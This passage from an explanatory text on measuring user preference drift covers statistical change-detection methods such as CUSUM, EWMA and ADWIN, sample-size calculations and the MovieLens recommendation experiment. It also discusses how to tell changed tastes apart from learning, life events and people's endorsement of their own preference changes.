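Larger changes were sometimes harder to detect. With a lower threshold, the alarm missed 8% of changes of about 33 points but 96% of changes of 50 points, because the classifier adapted faster to the larger ones. Minato and colleagues studied abrupt changes, but slow drift should produce even less error, since a model that keeps learning never falls far behind the user's preferences.

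### What one year of scores can show

The simplest test with a fixed reference compares the first 12 weeks of the year with the last 12. The middles of the two periods are 40 weeks apart, so the average gap is 0.8 SD. Each 12-week average still carries some noise, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12}} = 0.41$$

The gap is 1.96 standard errors, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level. A researcher using this test would miss the drift about half the time, even though the taste has moved by one standard deviation.

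A trend test uses all 52 scores by fitting a straight line through them. With $n$ weekly scores, the standard error of the slope is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

or 0.0092 SD a week for $n = 52$. The true slope of 0.02 is 2.2 times as large, which raises the chance of detection to about 58%. Waiting helps much more than changing the test. After two years the slope is 6.1 standard errors from zero and the researcher would almost certainly find it, provided the drift had continued at the same rate.

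These calculations assume that the noise is independent from week to week. Real scores usually have some autocorrelation, which means that neighbouring weeks resemble each other. For example, someone absorbed in an election will score high for several weeks running. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for spotting changes in incoming data, points out that social media users' behaviour depends on their own past and on their friends.

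If the correlation between one week's noise and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further week, 12 scores carry about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. The standard error of the comparison between the two ends of the year rises from 0.41 to 0.67, and the chance of detecting the drift falls from 50% to about 22%. An analyst who ignored the correlation and used 0.41 as the standard error would declare a change in about 23% of people whose taste had not changed, instead of the intended 5%.

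### Adding up small deviations

A researcher can check each score as it arrives instead of waiting for the end of the year. The standard threshold alarm in factories is the Shewhart chart, which signals when a measurement lies more than 3 SD from a fixed reference. It tests each measurement separately, so it would not signal after ten scores in a row at 1 SD above the reference, even though such a run would be very unlikely by chance.

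The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such deviations. If $y_t$ is the week's score minus the fixed reference, in SDs, the sum for upward changes is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

and the test signals when $C_t$ exceeds $h$. A second sum, with the sign of $y_t$ reversed, covers downward changes.

The slack, $k$, is the amount subtracted every week. With $k = 0.5$, a score of 0.8 adds 0.3 to the sum and a score of 0.2 subtracts 0.3. While the taste stays at the reference, the subtraction keeps pulling the sum back to zero, its minimum. The threshold, $h$, is how large the sum must grow to raise an alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average rises by 0.1 SD after the 500th observation. One threshold detected the change 60 observations later, but halving it produced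 a false alarm at observation 112.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a handbook chapter on quality control, works through 15 simulated measurements whose average rises by about 1.3 SD after the seventh. No measurement crosses the 3-SD limits, but the CUSUM, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, signals at the twelfth.

The handbook also gives average delays for both tests, counted in measurements. JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes matching figures and also covers a shift of 0.25 SD. The row for no shift shows the average time to a false alarm.

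| Lasting shift | 3-SD chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 SD | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 38 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects shifts of 0.5 and 1 SD about four times as fast as the 3-SD chart, with fewer false alarms. The 3-SD chart is slightly faster only for very large shifts, and some engineers run both. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar contrast in escalator maintenance records. A CUSUM signalled a change by the sixteenth observation, but a Shewhart chart missed it, even with limits tight enough to give a false alarm every 50 observations.

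Each halving of the shift makes the CUSUM's delay almost four times as long, from 10 to 38 to 139. According to Xie and colleagues, when false alarms must be rare, the shortest delay any test can achieve is inversely proportional to a measure of the distance between the old and new distributions. For a shift in the average, that distance is half the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the shortest achievable delay. They also report a proof that a version of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay among tests with the same false-alarm rate. But the proof applies to a sudden change of known size, and drift is gradual and its size is unknown.

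### How slack hides a slow drift

In the worked example, a slack of 0.5 SD hides the drift for its first 25 weeks. Until then, the taste is less than 0.5 SD above the reference, so the average weekly contribution to the sum is negative. Without noise, the sum would start to rise in week 26 and pass 5 in week 47, when the taste would have moved by 0.94 SD. Noise often triggers the alarm earlier, because a run of high scores can raise the sum before the drift alone would.

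A smaller slack also brings the alarm forward. The usual rule, given by Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, is to set the slack to half the shift one wants to detect. A drift keeps growing, so the rule doesn't give a single value, but it favours a small slack for catching drift early. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* quotes published delays for drifts of many speeds. With a slack of 0.25 and a threshold of 8, a CUSUM chart takes 35 observations on average to detect a drift of 0.02 SD per observation. A direct calculation gives nearly 60 for the 3-SD chart. With weekly observations, even a well-chosen test therefore takes about 35 weeks to find this drift, by which time the taste has moved by 0.7 SD.

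Zou, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*, compared several tests on steady drift. The table shows some of their average delays, as Knoth quotes them. Each test gives about one false alarm in 1,730 observations and detects changes in only one direction. The last column is for a weighted average, which is explained below.

| Drift per observation | CUSUM, slack 0.25 | CUSUM, slack 0.50 | CUSUM, slack 0.75 | Weighted average |
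|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 SD | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 |
| 0.005 SD | 87 | 99 | 112 | 84 |
| 0.01 SD | 57 | 62 | 69 | 56 |
| 0.05 SD | 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.1 SD | 15 | 15 | 14 | 16 |

Slack hardly affects how soon a CUSUM detects fast drift, but it changes the detection time for slow drift by weeks or months. If the speed of the drift is unknown, the researcher can run several CUSUMs with different slacks at once, but each must then have a higher threshold because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) instead estimates the size of the change from a short window of recent data and uses the estimate to update the sum.

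A small slack also requires an accurate reference. The average of 12 weekly scores has a standard error of 0.29 SD. If that average is 0.29 SD too low, every later score looks 0.29 SD too high. A slack of 0.5 is large enough to cancel that error, but with a slack of 0.25 the sum climbs by an average of 0.04 a week until it gives a false alarm. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 SD would take 100 weeks of scores from before the drift began, which few researchers will have for one person.

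A rolling reference would also make the CUSUM useless. If the reference is the previous 12 weeks, the average deviation stays at 0.13 SD, which is below either slack value, so the sum builds up only by chance.

After an alarm, the last week in which the sum stood at zero gives a rough date for the change. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) uses this estimate for sudden changes. For slow drift the date tends to be late, because the sum can keep returning to zero long after tastes have begun to change. A researcher looking for the cause should also examine the months before that date.

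### Weighted averages, trend charts and adaptive windows

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent scores the most weight and lets older ones fade:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\,z_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the week's score and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest score. The test signals when $z_t$ moves too far from the fixed reference. It behaves like a Shewhart chart when $\lambda$ is large and more like a CUSUM when $\lambda$ is small. The weighted average in the table above uses $\lambda = 0.035$ and detects the slowest drifts slightly faster than the best CUSUM.

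Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* also quotes detection delays from a 1991 study for an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.133$ and a false alarm every 465 observations. This chart takes 38 observations to detect a drift of 0.018 SD and 32 to detect one of 0.024 SD, so it would take about 35 weeks to detect the drift in the example. If the example's drift were a quarter as fast, about 0.0056 SD, the EWMA would take 77 observations to detect it, and a chart that judges each observation alone would take 137.

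An EWMA used as a rolling reference fails like the others. If $\lambda = 0.2$, the average gap between each new score and the previous week's EWMA settles at $0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1$ SD.

Other tests look for a steady trend. For every possible starting date, they compare how well a flat line and a sloping line fit the scores, then use the date that most favors the slope. Zou and colleagues found that a chart of this kind had the best overall performance on linear drift when false alarms had to be very rare. It needs more computation than a CUSUM, which updates a single number. Its advantage also depends on the drift being roughly linear, but the exposure models described earlier mostly predict steps that shrink as a person's taste approaches the content they see.

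*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a popular test that doesn't require choosing a window length in advance. ADWIN keeps a window of recent data that grows while nothing seems to change. At each check, it tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two parts of any split differ by more than chance would allow, it signals a change and drops the older data.

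ADWIN detects jumps well, but gradual change is harder to detect because both parts of the window contain some of the drift. After a year of the example's drift, the two halves of the window differ by 0.52 SD, or 1.9 standard errors. That difference would fall just short of significance in a single test, and ADWIN's limit is stricter because it tests many splits. Once ADWIN signals, the drifted scores become the new reference, much as with a rolling reference.

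Dasari's simulations confirm that the difficulty is practical. They covered sudden, gradual and recurring changes, and ADWIN missed the gradual ones. ADWIN was at a disadvantage, since Dasari had tuned its settings on sudden changes and used a window of 500 observations, half the length of the gradual transition. Still, a company would probably tune a detector the same way, because sudden changes are easier to simulate and score. For models that didn't learn between retrainings, retraining at fixed intervals worked better than both kinds of alarm under gradual change. Measuring tastes against the original baseline on a fixed schedule has the same advantage, because it doesn't depend on an alarm going off.

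Published benchmark scores can hide slow detection. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) measures the permitted detection delay for a gradual change from the end of the change, not its start. A test that raised no alarm during a year of drift could therefore still get full credit for raising one soon afterwards. The rule can't be applied to a user whose taste keeps changing, because the change has no end.

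### Checking every week

Comparing two 12-week periods has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the researcher does it once, on a planned date. A researcher who instead tests the accumulated data every week and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms more often. With 50 equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%.

A CUSUM allows for repeated checking, but its guarantee concerns the average time between false alarms. If the monitoring goes on long enough, a false alarm is certain. Other tests keep the chance of ever giving a false alarm below a chosen level, however often and however long the researcher looks. One of them works with $S_n$, the plain sum of the first $n$ deviations from the reference. It signals when

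$$|S_n| \ge \sqrt{\left(n + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\right)\left(2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln(1 + n\tau^2)\right)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test. The researcher chooses $\tau$ in advance as a guess at the typical size of a change. This choice affects how quickly the test detects a change, but not the limit on false alarms.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the limit after 52 weeks is 22.0. A single planned test at that point would need a sum of only 14.1. The limit is higher because it allows for checking every week. In the example, the average sum after a year is 27.6, and it first crosses the limit in about week 45. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ would take until week 47, also ignoring noise.

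If drift starts after a year of stable taste, $S_n$ includes 52 weeks of scores without drift, and the average sum would take about 57 weeks of drift to cross the limit instead of 45. A late start hardly affects the CUSUM, because it keeps returning to zero during the stable year. Lifetime tests therefore suit a study that begins when people start using an assistant, while a CUSUM suits open-ended monitoring. Both calculations assume independent noise and an accurate reference.

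### From one user to a million

False-alarm rates that seem low for one person become a serious problem on a large platform. A 3-SD chart gives a false alarm once in 370 weeks for each user, so a million users whose tastes have not changed would produce about 2,700 false alarms every week.

Suppose 10,000 of the million users have drifted at the example's rate for a year. Each of them now has about a 2.5% chance of setting off the chart in a given week, so the chart would produce about 250 true alarms and nearly 2,700 false ones that week. Only about one alarm in 12 would come from a user whose taste had changed. Widening the limits to 4.9 SD would cut false alarms to about one a week, but true alarms would fall to less than one a week.

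Averaging scores across users reduces the noise that hides slow drift. With 10,000 users, the average has a standard error of 0.01 SD if their noise is independent. If they all drifted by 0.02 SD a week, the average would move by 0.08 SD in a month, well beyond what chance would explain. Detecting the same drift in one person takes most of a year.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because an election or a football tournament moves many people's scores together, and averaging doesn't remove that shared movement. If the noise in every pair of users' scores has a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the average cannot fall below 0.22 SD, however many users the company adds.

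An average also misses drifts in opposite directions, but the spread of the scores can reveal them. If half of the users move up by 0.02 SD a week and half move down, the SD of their scores, measured from each user's own reference, rises from 1 to about 1.44 over the year. With 10,000 users, the standard error of that figure is less than 0.01. The spread needs its own alarm for both rises and falls, since tastes can also become more alike.

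A larger spread isn't proof of drift, because more careless answering would also cause it. Splitting the questions into two halves helps tell these apart. If tastes have moved, users whose scores rose on one half will tend to see their scores rise on the other, whereas careless answering would produce no such pattern.

Subgroups show drifts in opposite directions more directly, provided the researcher chooses them beforehand. If users are sorted by how much they changed, the sorting itself guarantees that the groups changed differently, so that difference isn't evidence of drift. Even with preselected groups, testing 20 of them at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, so each test needs a stricter cutoff.

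The best way to combine the groups' results depends on how many groups are likely to move. Watson and colleagues ran a CUSUM on each of ten simulated data streams and compared two ways of combining the sums. Taking the largest sum detected the change faster when one or two streams had changed, while averaging the sums was faster when three or more had. With either method, opposite drifts do not cancel if each group has both an upward and a downward sum, because neither sum can go below zero.

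### How many people a comparison needs

An election that moves everyone's scores has little effect on the difference between two groups who live through it together. A comparison between, say, people who use an assistant and people who don't can therefore detect much smaller changes than a single average followed over time. The number of people it requires in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

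Here $d$ is the difference the researcher wants to detect, now measured in SDs of the differences between people. The first $z$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, which means a study of this size would find a true difference of $d$ four times out of five. With these values the numerator is 15.7.

A difference of 1 SD takes only 16 people per group, and one of 0.2 SD takes about 390. For 0.034 SD, the effect that an eight-week chatbot trial found, the formula gives

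$$n = \frac{15.7}{0.034^2} \approx 13{,}600$$

per group, or more than 27,000 people in all. Raising the power to 90% would increase this to about 18,200 per group.

Measuring everyone before the study starts reduces the number of participants needed, because some of the final differences between people existed at the start. If the correlation between first and last scores is $r$, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required number by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.7, the number needed per group falls from 13,600 to about 6,900. A study that expects to lose a fifth of its participants needs to recruit about 8,700 per group to finish with 6,900.

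The formula gives the same number whether people were randomly assigned to the two groups or chose for themselves whether to use the assistant. If they chose, the groups' preferences may have been diverging before anyone used it. A CUSUM also cannot show what caused a drift, because its sum grows just as fast when a new job changes someone's taste as when a feed does.

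## Telling a changed taste from learning and ordinary change

Suppose a CUSUM signals that Dana's choices have moved. In January she watched crime dramas on most evenings, and by December she picks documentaries half the time. At least five different things could have happened:

- She learned that the documentaries exist, because the service began to show them to her.
- She learned how much she enjoys them. She had expected them to be dry, and they weren't.
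- She grew tired of crime dramas.
- Something happened in her life, such as a new job that made her curious about economics.
- She came to want something different. A documentary that she knew just as well in January now appeals to her more.

Only a change in taste counts as preference drift. Dana can learn about documentaries or tire of dramas while her tastes stay the same. A life event may change her tastes or only her circumstances, and if it changes her tastes, the drift is natural. Research papers often blur these differences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that researchers also use "preference" for what people believe or know, so work on preference manipulation is often partly about manipulating beliefs.

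### Why choices don't separate belief from taste

A model of two lines shows why a record of Dana's choices can't settle the matter:

$$P(\text{documentary}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(E-A)}}$$

$$E = w \times m$$

As before, $E$ is the enjoyment she expects from a documentary, $A$ is what she expects from a crime drama, and $\beta$ is how consistent her choices are. Her taste, $w$, is how much she likes some quality, such as detailed reporting. Her belief, $m$, is how much of that quality she thinks a documentary has.

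Let $\beta = 5$, $A = 0.40$, $w = 0.5$ and $m = 0.4$. Then $E = 0.20$, and Dana picks a documentary on 27% of evenings. If she discovers that documentaries have twice as much of the quality as she thought, $m$ rises to 0.8, $E$ to 0.40 and the figure to 50%. The figure also rises to 50% if her taste doubles instead, so that $w$ is 1.0, or if she tires of crime dramas and $A$ falls to 0.20. Learning that documentaries are available can have the same effect. Someone who always expected 0.40 from both, but thought of documentaries on only 54% of evenings, would also go from 27% to 50% if the service showed them every evening.

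More choices of the same kind won't separate taste from belief, because those choices depend only on the product of the two. Consumption records don't contain beliefs, so *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) collects them by asking people. The consistency term is similarly hard to separate from taste. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from behaviour alone without normative assumptions.

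Some economists avoid the problem by assuming that tastes are stable. Stigler and Becker (1977), for example, attributed apparent changes in taste to accumulated experience with a good. Choice data alone can't refute this view or the opposite view that every change is a change of taste. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a measure of the person's beliefs, or an item about which the person has nothing left to learn.

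### The MovieLens experiment

The best evidence on how recommendations change beliefs comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed 1,006 MovieLens users for about six months in 2021. Their design separates the effect of bringing a film to a user's attention from the effect of recommending it.

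The site recommends films that a user would probably like anyway, so simply comparing recommended films with other films would mislead. The experimenters therefore randomised films within each user. For each user, they ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided the ranking into groups of three adjacent films. They then randomly assigned one film in each group to be recommendable, one to appear only in surveys and one to appear in neither. This gave each user three sets of 250 films with nearly equal predicted appeal.

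When users visited the site, they answered a survey about ten films, seeing only each film's title and poster. For each film they hadn't seen, they predicted their own rating and rated their certainty on a five-step scale. The homepage then showed eight recommendations from the recommendable set, with the site's predicted ratings. Each survey included two films that the site was about to recommend and two similar ones that it wasn't. The next survey asked about the same four films again, to record users' beliefs before and after the recommendations.

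The site couldn't track what users watched, so Aridor and colleagues used two measures of viewing. The first counted a film as watched if the user rated it. The second was stricter and also used survey answers about when the user had watched the film. The table gives the results for groups of three films that included at least one the site had recommended or surveyed users about.

| Share of films watched | Neither | Survey only | Recommendable |
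|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings measure | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Stricter measure | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

On the stricter measure, survey exposure added 0.2 percentage points and being in the recommendable set added another 1.8, or 90% of the combined effect. On the ratings measure, survey exposure added 1.1 points and being in the recommendable set added another 1.3, or 54%. Recommendation clearly does more than remind people that a film exists, but its share of the effect depends heavily on how one counts viewing. In a further comparison, limited to matched films from the surveys, the estimated extra effect was 1.2 points on both measures.

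Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra effect largely to information. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each additional point they expected to rate it. They were about 3 percentage points less likely to watch a film when they were most uncertain about it than when they were least uncertain. Recommending a film also led users to look it up, raising the chance that they opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Including a film in a survey had no such effect.

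Recommendations had little direct effect on users' beliefs. On average, a recommendation didn't detectably reduce a user's uncertainty or move their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Both effects were larger when the user had been more uncertain beforehand, as we would expect if users were learning. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the expected rating moved 0.055 points closer to the prediction.

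Changes of that size would explain little of the extra viewing. Given the links between beliefs and viewing, they would account for about 0.1 percentage points of an extra effect of 1.2 to 1.8 points, even if every expected rating moved upwards. But the second survey covered only films that the user still hadn't watched, so it missed the cases in which a recommendation had been most convincing. The five-step certainty scale was also coarse. The homepage may simply have given films more prominence than a survey did. The experiment shows that beliefs moved in the direction expected from learning, but not how much of the extra viewing resulted from those changes.

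*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, again finds that information had a stronger influence than bringing films to people's attention, particularly among less experienced consumers. Neither version tests whether tastes changed. In the model, an expected rating is closer to $E$ than to $m$, so it would rise if a user came to like the film's genre more, even if they learned nothing about the film.

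### Tests that tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about measures other than choices.

| Explanation | Ratings of familiar items | People who were already certain | After the exposures stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned that it exists | No change | No change | Lasts until forgotten |
| Learned how enjoyable it is | No change | Little change | Lasts |
| Tired of the alternative | Alternative falls | Change like others | Fades as appetite returns |
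| Life event | May change | Change like others | Follows the event |
| Changed taste | Change | Change too | Lasts or fades |

The most direct test uses items the person already knew well. If Dana has seen a documentary several times, she has little left to learn about it, so a higher rating in December suggests her taste has changed. Having her rate familiar dramas on the same dates would show whether she now gives everything higher scores.

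This test fails when people have tired of the particular items, because that can hide a growing taste for their kind. It also requires familiar items of the right kind, so it can't measure a taste for documentaries in someone who had never watched one. Researchers also can't run it on a page that displays predicted ratings, because Cosley and colleagues found in a 2003 experiment that such predictions swayed the ratings people gave to films they had already seen. Showing the same short clips in full at both dates, without predictions, avoids the last two problems, though people can tire of clips too.

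Belief questions can separate taste from knowledge if they ask about an item's features separately from how much the person likes those features. Asking Dana how much she expects to enjoy a documentary mixes the two. A researcher could instead ask how much detailed reporting she expects it to contain and how much she enjoys detailed reporting. If only the second answer rises, her taste may have changed.

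She may also have learned something about her own taste, because she had never tried detailed reporting before. Questions about the documentary would not reveal that kind of learning. Asking questions can also influence people. In the MovieLens experiment, including a film in a survey raised viewing by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering.

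Another approach is to give people the same information in a different way. A researcher could randomly assign some people to read a good guide to documentaries and others to use a feed that shows documentaries for three months. If both groups change their choices equally, the information alone was enough to cause the change. If the feed has a larger effect, familiarity from repeated exposure may have changed people's tastes.

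The comparison is fair only if people learn the same things from the feed as from the guide. They may trust the feed more, or skim the guide. Some things can also be learned only from experience, and Dana can't learn from a written description what watching a three-hour documentary is like. So even if the feed has a larger effect, the difference could come from learning. Equal effects don't rule out a change of taste either, since a persuasive guide can change what people want.

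Learning should slow down as uncertainty falls, which suggests looking at whether the change levels off. In a standard model of learning, the enjoyment that a person expects after $n$ experiences is

$$m_n = m_0 + \frac{n}{n+k}\,(q - m_0)$$

where $m_0$ is the initial expectation, $q$ is the true enjoyment, and $k$ is the number of experiences that the initial expectation is worth. Someone who starts at 0.30, with $q = 0.70$ and $k = 100$, reaches 0.50 after 100 experiences and 0.60 after 300. But taste also levels off under the mere exposure rule described earlier. With $\gamma = 0.0069$ and content at 0.70, it reaches 0.50 after 100 exposures and 0.65 after 300. Noisy scores would rarely tell such similar curves apart.

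A better test is to compare people who began with different degrees of certainty. If Dana's friend starts out four times as certain as Dana ($k = 400$), the learning model predicts that after 100 experiences the friend will reach 0.38 and Dana 0.50, while mere exposure predicts 0.50 for both. The MovieLens results resemble the learning pattern, because beliefs moved more when the user had been uncertain.

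Even this pattern isn't conclusive. Kanwal and Tran cite research on how making a choice can change a person's later preferences. This happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Uncertain people may therefore change more because they learn more, because their tastes are easier to change, or both. A large change is stronger evidence of a changed taste in people who were certain from the start.

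The last test reverses the exposure. If a feed has made Dana like documentaries through familiarity, months of crime dramas should move her taste back. If she has learned what documentaries are like, she should retain that knowledge and her taste should last. Reversal is therefore evidence against learning, but it can also happen because people forget that an item exists when nothing reminds them of it, or because a rest from dramas restores Dana's appetite for them. A failure to reverse is equally ambiguous, because biased assimilation would make Dana resist the content meant to move her back. A randomised reversal needs long trials, which a later section covers.

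Persistence alone doesn't show that taste has changed, because knowledge persists too. If Dana stops using the service and still watches documentaries a year later, she may like them more, or she may know where to find good ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. Such a change in belief could alter many of people's choices without altering what they want. A break from the system can rule out temporary shifts, but any change that remains could still be learning.

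The best evidence of changed taste would be people rating familiar items higher than before, even though they were already certain about those items and still describe them the same way. Even then, life events could have caused the change.

### How often life events change preferences

People's preferences change often enough in ordinary life to matter for any drift monitor. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same preferences again.

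The main analysis covers 470 events that participants had completed or that were still under way. After 17.5% of them, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. Those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average. This comes to about 82 events, or roughly one for every two participants in three months. The result depends strongly on how large a move has to be:

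| Minimum move in a rating | Share of events with two to five such moves |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

These figures don't show how much change the events caused, because the estimate leaves out events that participants had cancelled or delayed. Without those events for comparison, nobody can tell how often ratings move by 3 points when nothing has happened. Random error could account for much of the total. If one rating in ten moved that far by chance, independently of the others, about 11% of events would meet the criterion without any real change. The published data include reports of cancelled and delayed events, so other researchers could compare them with the events that took place.

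The rate also may not apply to other people or preferences. Nearly all participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They picked preferences they thought the event might affect, which probably makes the rate higher than for preferences in general. The main analysis compares ratings only two weeks apart, so it doesn't show how many of the moves lasted. Participants kept rating the same preferences in later surveys, so other researchers could use those ratings to check this too.

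Still, a change of 3 points in two weeks looks very different from the drift of a fiftieth of a standard deviation a week in the earlier example. A sudden jump that coincides with an event in the person's life suggests an ordinary cause. Gradual life changes, such as settling into a new city, are harder to distinguish from a feed's influence because they move tastes at about the same speed as a feed might. Researchers can check for both sudden and gradual life changes by asking people about recent events at every survey.

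Conversation logs may not be a good substitute for asking users. Li and colleagues used the study to set the rate of change in a test of AI assistants. In the test, simulated users mention life events without stating their new preferences. On 200 questions with five options each, GPT-6 Astra identified the current preference 28.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Human judges had an easier task, in which they saw the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority of three judges picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. An assistant that misses such changes would be unreliable at telling a user's natural drift from drift it caused.

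### When valuing something is a kind of learning

Learning is harder to distinguish from a change in wants when values are involved. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform people in two ways at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which teaches people what it is like in a way nothing else could and tends to change what they care about. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, add that people can't fully anticipate these changes, which limits their ability to plan for them.

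Agnes Callard, another philosopher, describes a slower process in her book *Aspiration* (2018). An aspirant works towards a value they don't yet fully hold. Someone might take a music class because they want to love classical music, although they can't yet hear most of what makes it worth loving. As they learn to hear it, they also come to value it.

In such cases, $w$ and $m$ in the two-line model change together for the same reason. Suppose an assistant suggests that a user visit a lonely neighbour, and after several months the user cares more about kindness. The visits have taught the user what kindness can do for someone, and the user's values have also changed. The tests above cannot separate these changes because they are designed to detect one or the other. Giving the user the same information another way would not separate them either, because on Paul's account, as described in *Epistemically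 Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015), some lessons require the experience itself.

Neither account closely describes someone whose values shift through thousands of small exposures. Paul's examples are striking experiences that people can usually identify, and Callard's aspirants are trying to change. A person scrolling through a feed may not have had such an experience or be trying to change. Still, the accounts show that researchers can't assume a person whose values have changed has learned nothing.

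### Asking whether the person endorses the change

Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. People also have meta-preferences about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender gradually gave him the taste, it would induce drift, but he would welcome it.

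Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Their proposal is about evaluating changes, so it doesn't compete with the tests above. A person's endorsement doesn't show whether a taste has changed or what changed it, and people can endorse learning, natural drift and induced drift alike.

People can care as much about how a preference changed as about the result. Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes preference-change preferences. For example, a person may be glad to have learned to like vegetables through cooking lessons, yet object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages. They discuss an argument that hidden methods interfere with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference.

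Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user might ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell a user that it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals and ask whether that is right. But asking for consent to one item at a time would miss gradual drift, because each item's effect is too small to be worth refusing. The recommender would have to ask about the direction in which many recommendations together would move the user.

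The main objection is that the person's endorsement may have drifted too. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but accept that a recommender could try to change them, and say that nobody knows how easy this would be. Kanwal and Tran's formal version, under which a change passes if the person would endorse its whole course judged by their final preferences, has the same weakness. A system that made someone a committed conspiracy theorist would pass, because that person would now approve of the change. Kanwal and Tran add other conditions, including limits on manipulation, partly because endorsement isn't enough.

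Before Dana starts using a system, a researcher can record her meta-preferences by asking which of her tastes and values she would like to strengthen, weaken or keep, and which ways of changing them she would accept. This record helps because her later approval of a change could itself be a result of drift. That objection is much weaker if she also welcomed the change in advance. A change she rejects both before and afterwards is hard to defend.

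A change is difficult to classify when the person rejects it in advance and endorses it afterwards. This can happen to someone who becomes a conspiracy theorist, but also to someone who expected to hate opera and came to love it. Earlier answers aren't automatically more reliable, since people tend to underestimate how much their tastes will change. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that for transformative choices, a person's own judgement may not identify a single best option, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

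Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to combine the standpoints. Richard Pettigrew suggests a weighted combination of the values of past, present and future selves, which leaves open how to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper considers a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction from every standpoint. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies this rule, so in practice a system following it would often do nothing.

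Giving all the weight to the original standpoint can stop people from changing when they have good reason to. Tomašev and colleagues model a user whose values respond to random exploration, other people, experience of the world and an assistant that pulls the user towards its record of their past values. Suppose only experience and the assistant operate, with equal strength. The user's value starts at 0.30, and experience alone would eventually take it to 0.70. If the assistant never updates its record, the value stops at 0.50. If it does update, the value still reaches 0.70, but later. In the first case, a monitor would show a rise of 0.20, although the assistant held the value 0.20 below where it would otherwise have gone.

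## What the taste would have been without the system

In the last example, whether the assistant raised or lowered the user's value depended on which alternative we compared it with. So the claim that a system caused a change has no definite meaning until someone names the alternative.

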